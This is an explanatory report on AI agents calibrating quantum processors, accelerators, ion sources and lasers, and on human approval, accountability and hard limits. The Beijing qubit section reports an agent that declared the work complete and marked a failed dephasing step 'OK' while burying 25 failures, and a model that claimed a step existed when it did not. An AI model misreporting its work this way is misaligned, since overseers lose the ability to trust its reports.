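# How far AI can take over routine expert calibration and oversight, and what people remain accountable for

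## What counts as a routine calibration or oversight task?

Hospitals, laboratories and factories employ skilled people to keep equipment within set limits and to check work before it goes out. Much of this work is a repeated cycle in which someone takes a reading, judges it, makes a small correction, and takes another reading to see whether the correction worked. AI systems now do some of this work on live equipment. Organisations considering handing over more need to establish which parts an AI system does reliably and who is accountable for the result.

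Checking the balance in a hospital pharmacy is a simple example of a routine calibration task, in which a technician observes, judges, adjusts and verifies. Every morning she puts a 100-gram reference weight on the pan and reads the display, which today shows 100.03. The pharmacy allows an error of 0.01 grams, so she judges the balance to be out of tolerance, runs its adjustment routine, and weighs the reference again. If the display now shows 100.00, she logs the reading and staff can start weighing ingredients.

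Verification matters because a system can look correctly calibrated when it isn't. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), a company's account of work on its own machines, gives an example. QuEra builds quantum computers that use lasers to control atoms, and each laser has to hold an exact frequency. After a disturbance, a laser can settle stably at a neighbouring frequency and appear to be correctly locked. Only a comparison with an absolute wavelength reference exposes the mistake.

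### Calibration, drift and agents

Measurement scientists define calibration more narrowly than most engineers do. In the international vocabulary of the field, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), calibration has two steps. Someone compares an instrument's readings with known standards, accounting for the uncertainty in both, and then uses that comparison to turn later readings into measurement results. Changing the instrument so that it reads correctly is a separate operation. In its entry on *adjustment of a measuring system*, JCGM warns against confusing the two, because calibration has to come before adjustment and the instrument must usually be calibrated again afterwards. Strictly speaking, then, the pharmacy technician performs two calibrations with an adjustment between them.

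Quantum laboratories use "calibration" for the whole job of measuring how a system behaves and setting its parameters so that it performs as required. *Case Study* (Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an account by MIT and OpenAI of an AI system at work on a superconducting chip, describes a sequence of measurements in which each one yields values that often define the next. This wider sense is more useful for questions of automation, because whoever takes over the job usually takes over both the measuring and the setting.

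The work has to be repeated because systems drift. JCGM's entry on *instrumental drift* defines it as gradual change in an instrument's own properties, excluding the effects of any recognised outside influence. Much of what pushes QuEra's lasers off target would not count, because it is caused by temperature, vibration and pressure. Engineers still call it drift, using the word for any gradual change that makes earlier settings wrong.

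Machine-learning researchers also use "calibration" to describe how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that attaches 90% confidence to each of a hundred answers is well calibrated if about ninety are right. This is separate from whether an instrument is accurate, so an AI system could keep the pharmacy balance on target every day and still be badly overconfident about the few difficult readings, where a person would most want a reliable warning.

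An oversight task follows the same loop as calibration, except that someone watches a process or reviews a piece of work and then decides whether to accept, correct or stop it. For example, a pharmacist reads the technician's log before releasing a batch.

An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software or instruments. The International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly describes agents as planning, reasoning and using tools to accomplish real-world tasks, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. An ordinary control program also acts through instruments, but it follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance, while an agent selects its next step as it goes.

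### Which part of the task the machine does

Engineers were arguing about how much of such a loop to give to a machine long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces the discussion back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote operation of undersea equipment. A single scale of this kind answers the question of how much. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added the question of which part. They divided a task into four stages, and an engineer can automate each of them to a different degree:

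1. acquiring information
2. analysing it
3. selecting a decision
4. carrying the decision out

The stages match the technician's loop, except that her "judging" covers both analysis (the balance reads 0.03 grams high) and decision (adjust it now, or take it out of service and call the manufacturer). Verification repeats acquisition and analysis.

A pharmacy could buy a balance that records its own readings, compares them with the tolerance and, at the press of a key, adjusts itself with a built-in weight. The balance would then handle acquisition, analysis and execution, while the technician would still decide whether to adjust it. Her job would also change from handling weights to reading a trend on a screen. Parasuraman and colleagues make the general point that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

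The MIT laboratory had divided its work along similar lines before it used an agent. A researcher defined the measurement, and the laboratory's software compiled the pulses, recorded the returning signal, plotted it and fitted a model where one existed. The researcher then used the plot and the software's measure of fit to decide whether to repeat the measurement with new parameters or accept it. If the researcher accepted it, the software stored the new values. Software therefore already handled most of the acquisition, much of the analysis and all of the final storage. Yankelevich and colleagues gave the agent the researcher's role of choosing what to measure and deciding whether the result was good enough. Reporting only that "AI calibrated the processor" omits this division of work between the agent and the existing software.

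### Four arrangements between a person and an AI

There are now many scales for rating the autonomy of AI agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, groups these scales by whether they rate the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. Four arrangements cover most of what organisations do for calibration and oversight.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | What a person does while the system runs |
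|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | Reads, analyses and recommends | Decides and acts |
| The AI acts after approval | Prepares an action and waits | Approves, changes or refuses it |
| The AI acts under supervision | Decides and acts | Watches, and intervenes when needed |
| The AI writes a fixed controller and leaves | Nothing, once the program is in service | Maintains the program and responds when it reports a failure |

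Advice and approval are less distinct than they appear in the table. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, defines purely assistive applications as those that cannot start any further action until a user confirms. The only difference between a balance that recommends an adjustment and one that offers to perform it may be a button for the user to confirm.

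Approval can mean different things. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver does not see every step. The agent turns to the user when it fails, reaches a high-risk state, or meets a condition on which the user asked to be consulted. The paper leaves open how to keep approvals from becoming meaningless and how an agent should recognise a consequential action that nobody listed beforehand. The blogger Vivek Haldar asks whether the person in the loop is approving the result, the path to it, the agent's reading of the goal, or the evidence it chose to trust. In the pharmacy, a person who approves the new setting has not necessarily approved the choice of reference weight.

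Supervision requires a different kind of attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports on a study by the AI company Anthropic of people who use its programming agent. Experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. This is somewhat encouraging, but the company was analysing its own product, and programmers can usually reverse a bad edit, while a pharmacist cannot reverse a dose that a patient has taken.

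The fixed controller differs from the other arrangements. At QuEra, Anthropic's model Claude designed, wrote and tested a program that restores a laser's lock. The program now runs on the test bench without any AI model, although tuning the lock still involves the AI. The five roles described by Feng and colleagues don't cover this case, because they describe how a user relates to a running agent. In a 2020 text on the STS Roundtable site, Ben Shneiderman objected that one-dimensional scales only represent cases in which more automation means less human control. QuEra's program fits his objection because it needs no operator, but engineers can read every rule in it. The hardware interface also sets bounds and emergency stops that hold whatever the AI model does.

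A task need not stay in one arrangement. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose rules for moving an agent up through tiers, separately for each skill: it observes, then drafts for full review, then acts after approval, then acts under monitoring. The central quantity is the correction rate,

ρ = outputs that a person had to correct ÷ all outputs in a fixed window.

An agent leaves the observation stage on human authorisation alone. Each later promotion requires ρ to be lower than it was three windows earlier and at or below a set threshold. Where a validated quality score exists, a set proportion of outputs must pass that too. A recorded human authorisation is also required, so the agent can never promote itself, but demotion is automatic when ρ climbs too high. Weber and Taneja concede that ρ also falls when the reviewer stops looking, and they recommend monitoring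 the reviewer with periodic planted checks. The design is sensible but has little evidence behind it yet. Their company's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per arm, relied on a language model to score the quality of written answers, and did not test the promotion rule.

### Routine tasks and high-stakes settings

A task is routine when it comes up often, has a known target and gives quick feedback, however much skill it takes. Restoring the lock on one of QuEra's lasers after a severe disturbance used to take one specific expert, who had to drive to the laboratory if the lock broke at night. The task is still routine because locks break often, the engineers know the right wavelength in advance, and the instruments show within moments whether the recovery worked.

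Frequency matters because it provides cases to practise and test on. The target gives everyone something to check against, and quick feedback helps show which action caused a result. A radiologist who reads screening images sees plenty of cases but may not learn of a missed tumour until months or years later, so her work is frequent but not fully routine.

A task can be routine even if nobody knows the best settings in advance, provided a measurement can show which of two attempts is better. QuEra's specialists tune a laser lock through twelve interdependent parameters, and although no formula gives the best combination, they can compare attempts by measuring noise. The work is harder when nobody can say beforehand what a good result looks like. Yankelevich and colleagues write that laboratories can automate parts of their workflow when the analysis is unambiguous and the behaviour predictable,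 but that new chip designs and unfamiliar physics often lack both conditions. Routine is therefore a matter of degree. QuEra reports that an expert needed 5 to 10 minutes to restore a lock, 15 to 30 minutes to tune one, and weeks to bring a laser into service at a new operating point.

Stakes come from the setting and depend on how large the harm could be, whether anyone can reverse it, and who bears it. In a school laboratory, a balance that reads 2% high spoils the pupils' experiment for an afternoon. In the pharmacy, the same error reaches patients who had no say in how the hospital checks its equipment, and some of the harm may be permanent. QuEra describes a similar contrast in its own business. A laser fault stalls the queue on a machine that runs short jobs, but on one that computes for hours or days it can corrupt a result beyond what error correction can salvage. A routine task can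 therefore have a high-stakes setting, which is where people are most tempted to hand the task over and where mistakes do the most harm.

### Accountability, recovery and liability

Suppose the pharmacy puts an agent in charge of the balance at night. The agent adjusts the balance against a damaged reference weight, checks its work against the same weight, and logs the calibration as successful. The doses staff weigh out the next morning are too weak.

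Accountability is the duty to explain a decision or outcome and to bear its consequences. The chief pharmacist, who authorised the arrangement, owes patients and inspectors an explanation and may lose her post over it.

The more urgent tasks fall to the pharmacist on duty, who has to take the balance out of service, return it to the last settings known to be good, trace the batches and tell the wards. This is responsibility for recovery, the duty to stop a failing system, restore it and inform those affected. It includes the power and the means to do so. If he cannot switch the agent off, or no one kept the earlier settings, he is nominally responsible but cannot carry out the duty.

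Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Depending on the law and the facts, the hospital, the maker of the balance or the supplier of the agent could be liable, even without knowing about the damaged weight.

In a small workshop, one person may carry out all of these duties. In a hospital, they are divided among different people, and an arrangement that covers one duty can neglect another. The record of authorisations that Weber and Taneja require would show who put the agent in charge of the balance. This would help with accountability, but it would not help the wards. Haldar asks whether someone who has clicked a button for a hundred successful runs can still rescue the task when the agent fails on the next one. If not, the hospital can hold someone responsible for the failure but has nobody who can repair the damage.

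## How well do AI agents calibrate instruments while they stay in the loop?

Agents now calibrate live quantum processors in at least two laboratories, and other groups have connected them to particle accelerators and to the ion sources of a fusion device. In each case the AI model keeps working while the instrument runs, unlike QuEra's laser program, which needs no model once it is in service. The agents complete most standard measurements when the signal is clear, but they are less reliable at deciding whether a doubtful result is good enough.

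### Why a qubit needs calibrating

A superconducting qubit is a small circuit that can hold energy only in certain fixed amounts. Its two lowest energy levels serve as the 0 and 1 of a quantum computer. To move the qubit from 0 to 1, the laboratory sends it a microwave pulse of the right strength and length, at a frequency that matches the gap between the two levels. Nobody knows these values precisely in advance, because no two fabricated circuits are identical. The six qubits on the chip that Yankelevich and colleagues used at MIT had nominally the same design, but each behaved differently.

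Researchers read a qubit indirectly, through a resonator, a neighbouring circuit whose frequency shifts slightly when the qubit changes state. For the first qubit on the MIT chip, the resonator sat at about 7,292.8 MHz and the shift was 0.17 MHz, roughly one part in 43,000. If researchers have the resonator's frequency slightly wrong, they will not detect the qubit at all.

The measurements therefore have a fixed order. Researchers first find the resonator and a probe power low enough not to disturb the qubit. Once the readout works, they sweep a second pulse across a range of frequencies until the qubit responds, which gives the qubit's frequency. They then vary the strength of that pulse to find the setting that takes the qubit fully from 0 to 1. They need this setting before they can measure the relaxation time (T1), which is how long the qubit stays in 1, or the dephasing time (T2), which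 is how long a mixture of 0 and 1 keeps the phase that quantum algorithms depend on.

A wrong value early in calibration affects every later step, and the problem may not show up until much later. Yankelevich and colleagues write that diagnosing a failure can mean revisiting measurements from dozens of steps earlier. Qubits also drift, and a microscopic defect can appear on the chip without warning, so a measurement that worked one day may fail the next. For a new experiment with many qubits, the preliminary calibration can take months and thousands of measurements.

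### Forty measurements at MIT

Each measurement at MIT followed the same five steps: define, measure, plot, assess and update. The agent defined the measurement and assessed the result, and the laboratory's existing software did the rest. When searching for a resonator, for example, the agent chose which frequencies and powers to sweep and how many repetitions to average, then judged whether a dip in the plotted signal was real. If the result was unclear, it tried again with new settings.

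The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, inside OpenAI's Codex app, and operated the instruments through the laboratory's notebook software. It could see plots, raw data, logs and the measurement database.

To prepare, the researchers spent several months working out what an agent needs to know. They settled on details of the set-up, the chip designs, the source code of the laboratory's software and a collection of "skills". Each skill is a written guide to one measurement. It lists the calibrations that must come first, gives advice on settings, explains the physical reasons the measurement might fail, and shows example plots of good and bad results.

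Nobody had measured the test chip before. The agent found all six resonators by picking six small, regularly spaced dips out of a background with much larger fluctuations. The researchers then asked it for a standard set of 40 measurements across the four fixed-frequency qubits, and intervened to improve four of the 40. The agent needed no help on the first qubit.

Completing 36 of 40 measurements without intervention is a good result for a chip new to everyone, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The measurements come from four near-identical qubits on a single chip, so they are not 40 independent trials. The case study does not describe the four interventions or how the researchers decided that the other 36 measurements needed none. Yankelevich and colleagues call the chip a simple design and the measurements very simple compared with those for a novel experiment.

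OpenAI also had a stake in the outcome, since two of the five authors work there and the model is its product. According to the statement of contributions, the MIT authors built the measurement system and performed the experiments, while the OpenAI authors advised on the agent's infrastructure and commented on the text. The case study is fairly candid for a paper with vendor co-authors, and its most useful pages show the agent making a mistake.

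### The scan the agent wrongly accepted

The other two qubits on the chip were tunable. A current through a nearby line creates a magnetic flux, and the qubit's frequency rises and falls with that flux in a roughly sinusoidal curve. The task was to trace this curve. Because of the chip's design, the signal grew weaker farther from the top of the curve, and over much of the range it took experience to see it.

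The agent's first scans showed only noise. It changed the settings several times and found the qubit near its maximum frequency. After several more attempts to refine the scan, it stopped, noted that the fit was poor, and prematurely concluded that the signal was too faint for a good fit. A researcher told it to sweep a wider range of flux and suggested settings that might give cleaner features, and the agent eventually produced a better scan and fit.

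The agent then took a finer scan. Without prompting, it also checked whether each slice of the data contained a peak or just noise, which seemed to help moderately. It wrongly judged this scan acceptable. To save time, such scans cover only a narrow band around the qubit's predicted curve, and at the outer flux values the qubit had probably left that band. After the researcher pointed this out, the agent searched those regions with wider scans, found clear features, corrected the predicted curve and took a final scan that traced the qubit properly.

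So the agent could make the repair once someone told it that one was needed. It had the physics knowledge and technical skill but failed at assessment, once by giving up too early and once by accepting a result too early. The second mistake is more worrying because a wrong result reported as correct is a silent error, whereas an agent that gives up says so and a person can step in. This error came to light only because a researcher looked at the plot.

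Even the accepted scan contained an unknown feature near 4.8 GHz and an unexplained asymmetry. Whether such oddities matter depends on what the experiment is for, and Yankelevich and colleagues identify this judgment as a potential pitfall for agents.

Afterwards the agent did well again, completing the remaining calibrations at zero flux, where the signal was strong. It used the results to start an automated loop in the laboratory's software, which ran for twelve hours overnight and took 200 measurements across a range of flux values. The loop itself adjusted the settings and skipped points that failed, while the agent monitored it and later investigated a few of the failures manually.

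Yankelevich and colleagues report anecdotally that agents take longer than experienced researchers even when they arrive at the right settings, because they follow unpromising leads or miss an obvious physical cause. An expert needs about a day to characterise a set of fixed-frequency qubits and about a week for a tunable set. Adding more agents would not speed up the work, since each measurement takes minutes and the measurements run one after another. The published literature is also a poor source for learning the intuition this work needs, because it consists mostly of final, successful results.

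Agents free up the researcher's time. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 Sol helps run quantum computing experiments* (2026) quotes Yankelevich on leaving agents to measure overnight or while she works in the cleanroom, and on checking and steering them from her phone. The group now uses agents routinely for chips of this kind. Such remote supervision suits a setting where a bad scan wastes a few minutes of measuring time.

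### 112 qubits in Beijing

*Vibe Calibration* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, in which an agent characterised a processor with 112 tunable qubits. The researchers, who are based in China, built the agent's library of skills in three phases.

In the first phase, an expert supervised an agent on a single fixed-frequency qubit, reviewing every plot and deciding what to do next. A language model then condensed the validated steps into an initial library of skills. In the second phase, the agent worked alone on a chip with 16 tunable qubits, calling a remote expert when it met an error it did not recognise. Each expert intervention was added to the library as new error handling. In the third phase, the agent applied the finished library to the 112-qubit chip.

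The skills form a decision tree in which numerical tests determine whether to move from one measurement to the next. Several of the tests use R², a measure of how well a fitted curve explains the data, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Measurement | Result the agent may accept |
|---|---|
| Find the resonator | A dip more than three times the noise level |
| Find the qubit's frequency | A peak more than three times the noise level |
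| Check that the peak is the 0-to-1 transition | R² above 0.9, and a ratio of about 2 between the responses at different pulse strengths |
| Set the pulse strength | R² above 0.9, and a strength between 0.1 and 0.5 in the system's units |
| Measure T1 | A clean decay curve |
| Measure dephasing and refine the frequency | R² of at least 0.9, and a frequency correction that shrinks towards zero |

When a result fails its test, the agent returns to an earlier step or removes the qubit from later ones. For example, the ratio in the third row guards against a false peak that appears when the qubit absorbs two photons at once. If the ratio is wrong, the agent searches for the qubit's frequency again. These tests are a sensible answer to the weakness seen at MIT, because the decision to accept a result no longer depends only on how the model interprets a plot.

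In a 4.7-hour session, the agent obtained valid T1 values for 108 of the 112 qubits. The median was 96.2 microseconds, close to the 95.7 that an expert measured on the same chip. In a separate cross-check on 16 randomly chosen qubits, the agent and the expert agreed within measurement uncertainty on 14. They disagreed on the strength of the readout pulse for the other two, and Xu and colleagues report that the agent's choice gave marginally better results. The agent took 0.6 hours on the 16 qubits, and the expert took 3.8.

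The Beijing agent was about six times faster than a person, while the MIT agents were slower, probably because the work was different. The MIT agent chose its own settings and explored, one measurement at a time. The Beijing agent followed a tree of decisions that experts had made beforehand, and the laboratory's software measured up to 28 qubits at once. Much of the speed came from that software and the experts' earlier work.

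The choice of model also matters. Xu and colleagues trained the successful model on 120 examples of operator-approved steps, then gave it a new skill for a different chip. It loaded the new instructions in all six sessions and followed them fully in five, with one slip that it corrected. A model with the same architecture but different training data kept returning to the old procedure, and in one session its output described a step as written when no such step existed. A laboratory that replaces the model behind a working agent should therefore retest the whole setup.

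### Why the dephasing times differ

The agent did much worse than the expert on one measure, median dephasing time, which was 7.9 microseconds in the agent's campaign and 14.4 in the expert's.

The cause lies in where each of them set the flux. A tunable qubit's frequency f depends on the flux Φ, and a small disturbance δΦ shifts the frequency by approximately

δf ≈ (df/dΦ) · δΦ.

At the top of the curve, called the sweet spot, the slope df/dΦ is zero, so small fluctuations in flux barely affect the qubit's frequency. Slightly to either side, the slope is not zero, so flux noise turns into frequency noise and the qubit loses its phase sooner. The expert tuned each qubit to its sweet spot, while the agent did not fine-tune the flux and measured near the sweet spot.

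Xu and colleagues describe this as a choice of operating point and not a fault in the device. They are right about the chip, but the choice is still a shortcoming in the agent's work, because finding a good operating point is a large part of calibration. A user who kept the agent's settings would have qubits that typically hold their phase for about half as long. The acceptance tests could not catch the problem because they check whether a curve fits the data well, and a measurement can be accurate even at a mediocre setting.

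The 16-qubit cross-check did not detect it either, as the dephasing times showed no statistically significant difference. A test on so few qubits can easily miss a real difference, so the medians for the whole chip are better evidence.

### What lies behind "108 of 112"

The abstract of *Vibe Calibration* describes the 108 qubits as autonomously calibrated, a figure that counts those with a valid T1 measurement. The expert measured T1 on all 112. For dephasing, the agent obtained valid fits on 102 qubits and the expert on 110. To the system's credit, the tests had removed most of the missing qubits at earlier stages, so an engineer knows which ones to look at. The calibration also covers only single qubits. Operations that link pairs of qubits, which a quantum computer needs to do anything useful, remain future work.

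People did more than "zero human intervention" suggests. The 4.7 hours include reconnecting cables by hand. Automated scripts had already done the slow work of arranging the flux for each qubit before the published transcript of the agent's run begins. The procedure for that stage requires approval before new settings reach the hardware. At the start of the transcript, an operator tells the agent to run the laboratory's existing scripts and not to write its own. Xu and colleagues say they would return the library to the second phase whenever the large chip exposed a problem, and repeat this until a run passed without help. They do not say how many runs that took.

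The claim that the agent works four to five times faster than an expert on the full chip is based on an estimate that the expert would need 18 to 24 hours. The comparison on 16 qubits is more reliable because it was timed.

The transcript gives lower counts than the main text, and the paper does not explain the difference. The T1 measurement succeeded on 103 of 108 qubits. The dephasing measurement failed on all 25 qubits of one group, which Xu and colleagues attribute to readout or hardware conditions in that group. The agent identified its own settings as a possible cause and wrote a script to try again, but could not transfer the file to the laboratory's computer. It then declared the work complete. Its final table marks the dephasing step as OK and mentions the 25 failures in the same line, where a hurried reader might miss them.

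The agent also accepted all 83 dephasing fits in the other groups, although its summary gives medians ranging from about 19 to 3,433 microseconds. A qubit's total phase lifetime cannot exceed twice its T1, and the median T1 in this run was about 70 microseconds. The 3,433-microsecond figure might describe a narrower quantity that is not subject to this limit, but an experienced physicist would have checked.

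Much like the MIT group, Xu and colleagues say that people must still diagnose failures outside the library and the model's experience. They also caution that a completed run does not mean "every fitted parameter should be trusted without review".

### Agents at particle accelerators

Mistakes are more disruptive at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator at Berkeley Lab in California. It sends electrons around a ring to produce X-rays and ultraviolet light for more than 40 experimental stations. Any interruption of the beam stops dozens of experiments for at least half an hour, and sometimes for several hours. The control system has more than 230,000 channels, and knowledge of them is spread across many specialists.

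An agent called the Accelerator Assistant now works there. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) describe one of its tasks in detail in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*. A user asked, in a few sentences, for a test of the ring's adjustable magnets, whose gaps affect both the beam and the light it gives off. The agent had to look up the range of each gap over the previous three days, move the gap from its widest to its narrowest setting and back in 30 steps, and measure the beam's height along the way. It found the right channels, wrote the scripts, ran the sweep and plotted the results. As the physicists expected, these showed no significant difference between closing and opening the gaps.

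Preparing such a test by hand takes several hours, and with the agent it took a few minutes. Hellert and colleagues call this a speed-up of two orders of magnitude, which is fair for the preparation. The measurement still takes about an hour, so the whole job speeds up by much less. This single demonstration, whose outcome everyone expected, shows that the arrangement can work on a running machine, but the paper gives no failure rate.

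Operators at the light source must approve every action that writes to the control system, but the agent may read and analyse data freely. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the software that makes this possible. The agent produces a complete plan before it calls any tool, and the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps, which is better than a simple yes or no. However, approving one measurement script allows dozens of movements of each magnet, and an operator who does not read the generated code is trusting the agent's description of it.

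Other facilities handle operator approval differently. *Lightfall* (2026) presents a control platform for the stations that use such X-rays. The platform asks the operator for a yes or no in the chat window only before high-stakes actions. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on experience at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago. They recommend that the software support operator confirmation for any action that changes an instrument's state or cannot be undone, and that operators be able to override the agent immediately.

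These groups do agree that the equipment's safety does not depend on approval. Du and colleagues recommend that the tools or firmware enforce physical limits, rather than relying on the agent to respect them. At the *Lightfall* stations, device controllers and separate safety systems block dangerous commands from agents and people alike.

Accelerator tuning is also difficult because the target can be a matter of taste, which good software does not change. Fermilab's *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) reports that beam quality is sometimes subjective and that operators decide how finely to tune unless an experimenter asks for a tune or an alarm goes off. One operator remarked that operators are pickier on quiet shifts, a habit that an agent trained on their records would also learn.

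The number of agents in control rooms will probably grow. Reichel writes for the Advanced Light Source that one goal of the current projects is to install Osprey at seven US national laboratories. But agents are still new to the field. The *Report on the Advanced Linear Collider Study Group (ALEGRO) Workshop 2026* (2026) describes Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for choosing the next setting to try, as the most mainstream machine-learning technique at accelerators, and says language models are only beginning to be used.

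### Repeated tuning, and a narrower alternative

A fusion company in Beijing has tested an agent on a task closer to everyday calibration. The company's experimental device heats plasma with beams of fast particles, and the ion sources that produce the beams need repeated tuning, which can take weeks or months on a large source. An operator sets five parameters, fires a single discharge (a "shot"), reads the resulting curves and adjusts the settings for the next shot.

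The source's condition changes in ways that nobody can measure between shots. *Adaptive Control of Scientific Instruments with Nonstationary Responses through Multimodal Agents* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows three consecutive shots with identical settings that gave currents of 41.54, 0.00 and 33.65 amperes, so a single good reading after an adjustment is weak evidence that the adjustment worked. The agent in the paper takes into account recent shots, past cases and written procedures.

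Under supervision, the system extracted a beam in 86.8% of 409 shots across five ion sources. Extraction is only part of the aim, which also includes reaching a set voltage, power and pulse length without electrical arcs. Ordinary algorithms measure the curves, the language model proposes the next settings, and a separate program checks them against fixed limits before they reach the machine. Hardware interlocks provide the final protection.

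Shi and colleagues also replayed 455 earlier shots to four models and asked them to classify the quality of each. All four scored 0.21 to 0.32 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when given numbers extracted from the curves instead of pictures of them. This fits with two other projects. The MIT agent struggled with faint images and did somewhat better once it analysed the data slice by slice, and the Beijing quantum team chose to base its decisions on fitted values instead of screenshots. Laboratories that want dependable judgements from an agent would do well to give it measurements and keep the plots for the people who check its work.

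Some tuning does not need a language model. At CERN's Proton Synchrotron, which prepares beams for the Large Hadron Collider, a controller trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the splitting of each bunch of protons into three. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026) reports that the controller has run since 2023, has effectively removed the need for manual optimisation, and has kept the quality of the splitting consistent since 2025. The controller can do only this one job. Even so, the paper suggests that a simpler solution may be preferable, and that classical control methods might be enough with better use of the measurements now available.

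## What changes when the AI writes a fixed controller and then steps out?

A laboratory can also use a language model to write a narrow controller and then run that controller without the model. QuEra did this with the laser program that Claude wrote, in a pilot it reported in August 2026. Engineers can read and test the exact program that will run, whereas they can test only a sample of what a live agent might do. However, the program can handle only the kinds of fault its developers prepared it for.

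### How a laser loses its lock

QuEra's qubits are atoms, and the laser light that controls them must stay very close to a set frequency. QuEra gives the example of a 1 kHz tolerance either way, for infrared light that oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second. Lasers don't hold a frequency this precisely on their own. Even the most stable ones shift at random and have noise like radio static, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Tailoring record breaking laser stability* (2025).

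A feedback loop keeps measuring and correcting the error in the laser's frequency, and engineers call the laser locked while the loop holds it on target. No single part of QuEra's titanium-sapphire laser can adjust the frequency both far enough and finely enough, so the laser uses several. A birefringent filter makes the coarsest selection, and a second filter, called an etalon, makes a finer one. A piezo, a crystal that changes length under voltage, makes the fast final corrections.

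Because of the filters, the laser runs stably only in certain modes, each with its own wavelength. QuEra compares the frequency to a ball on a see-saw with dips in its surface. Ordinary disturbances rock the ball inside its dip, and the fine controls bring it back. A strong disturbance throws it into a neighbouring dip, which engineers call a mode hop. Levelling the see-saw no longer helps, because the ball now rests stably in the wrong place. Someone has to turn a coarse control past the point where the laser leaves the wrong mode, then quickly ease off so that it settles in the right one.

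A lock on the wrong mode looks like a good one because the loop's signal comes from an optical cavity, a pair of mirrors that resonates at many evenly spaced frequencies. A steady signal shows only that the laser matches one of them. To find out which one, the laboratory needs a separate instrument that measures absolute wavelength.

### The Model Hardware Standard

Claude operated the laser through the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification for connecting AI agents to physical devices. MHS began as a collaboration between Anthropic and the HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biology research centre in the United States. QuEra started using it in spring 2026, and Anthropic opened a research preview to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers that August.

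Anthropic describes a standard driver, a piece of software that translates between a computer and a device. The driver has simple commands for reading and writing values, such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". It also makes the device discoverable on the network, so engineers don't have to write a separate translator for each pair of machines.

The driver also stores facts that are usually found in a paper manual or an expert's memory, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users write these facts in plain language, or an agent interviews them and records the answers. The driver uses this information to generate a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

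According to QuEra, MHS enforces these safety limits at the hardware interface, which makes them hard limits. A written range alone is weaker. In *I gave Claude a laser*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an agent measuring a laser diode, the description of the command that sets the current gives a range of 0 to 5 amperes. The description informs the model, but only a program or circuit that checks the number can stop a bad command.

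Even enforced limits protect the equipment but not the experiment. The essay *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, on the elmerdata.ai blog, points out that a machine can stay within its permitted range while an agent uses up a unique sample or spoils a planned comparison. A "read" command can also do harm if it starts a measurement that consumes material. The limits also have to be correct, because a driver will presumably enforce a mistaken limit just as strictly.

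An agent can send commands through the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting models to software tools), a command line, or code files. Code files matter most for fixed controllers because they let an agent chain commands into a program that runs without the model reasoning at each step. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it could write a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

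Laboratories already had open standards for connecting instruments, including SiLA 2 and OPC UA LADS. The elmerdata.ai essay explains that such standards serve workflow software whose possible actions are fixed before a run. MHS is meant for a client that chooses its actions as it goes, but it is hard for outsiders to judge whether it serves such a client better than the existing standards do. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard*, reports that MHS works with any AI model but that only a handful of companies have access. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* adds that Anthropic has not announced a public schema or a governance model. Anthropic's claim that MHS cuts integration from weeks or months to hours or minutes therefore rests on its own and its partners' experience.

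### Building the relock controller

QuEra had long automated recovery from common laser disturbances, but rarer, more severe ones still needed an expert. A laser engineer, a software engineer, an algorithm designer and a tester had tried to replace that expert with a hand-written script. According to Digital Trends, the script took 150 seconds and succeeded 58% of the time. It could handle only the failures that the four had thought to list.

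Published accounts disagree about how long this script took to write. QuEra's press release (2026) and its longer article both give two to three weeks. Digital Trends reports months, and the elmerdata.ai essay traces a figure of several months to Anthropic's announcement. QuEra writes that the pilot took weeks to bring up, so if the shorter figure is right, Claude produced a much better program but did not necessarily develop it faster.

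For the pilot, QuEra gave Claude control of about $0.7 million of hardware on a dedicated testbed. Claude proposed a recovery, tried it on the laser, read the result and refined the program, and repeated this loop overnight. Digital Trends reports that four instances of Claude took part and that the overnight loop cut recovery time to six seconds, with a 96% success rate during development. The work covered hundreds of failure cases, including neighbouring modes, outdated calibrations and recoveries that caught the wrong mode.

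The finished controller receives no information about what disturbed the laser. It works in four steps:

1. It reads the current state of the instruments.
2. It classifies the disturbance, for example as a blocked beam, mechanical vibration, electrical noise that has upset the tuning, or a small or large frequency hop.
3. It runs the recovery for that class.
4. It reports success only if the cavity signal shows a lock and the absolute wavelength matches the target.

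The feedback loop still corrects the laser within microseconds. The controller supervises that loop and intervenes when it fails. A language model responds far too slowly to do the loop's job, and using one to handle recovery would add a delay to every fault.

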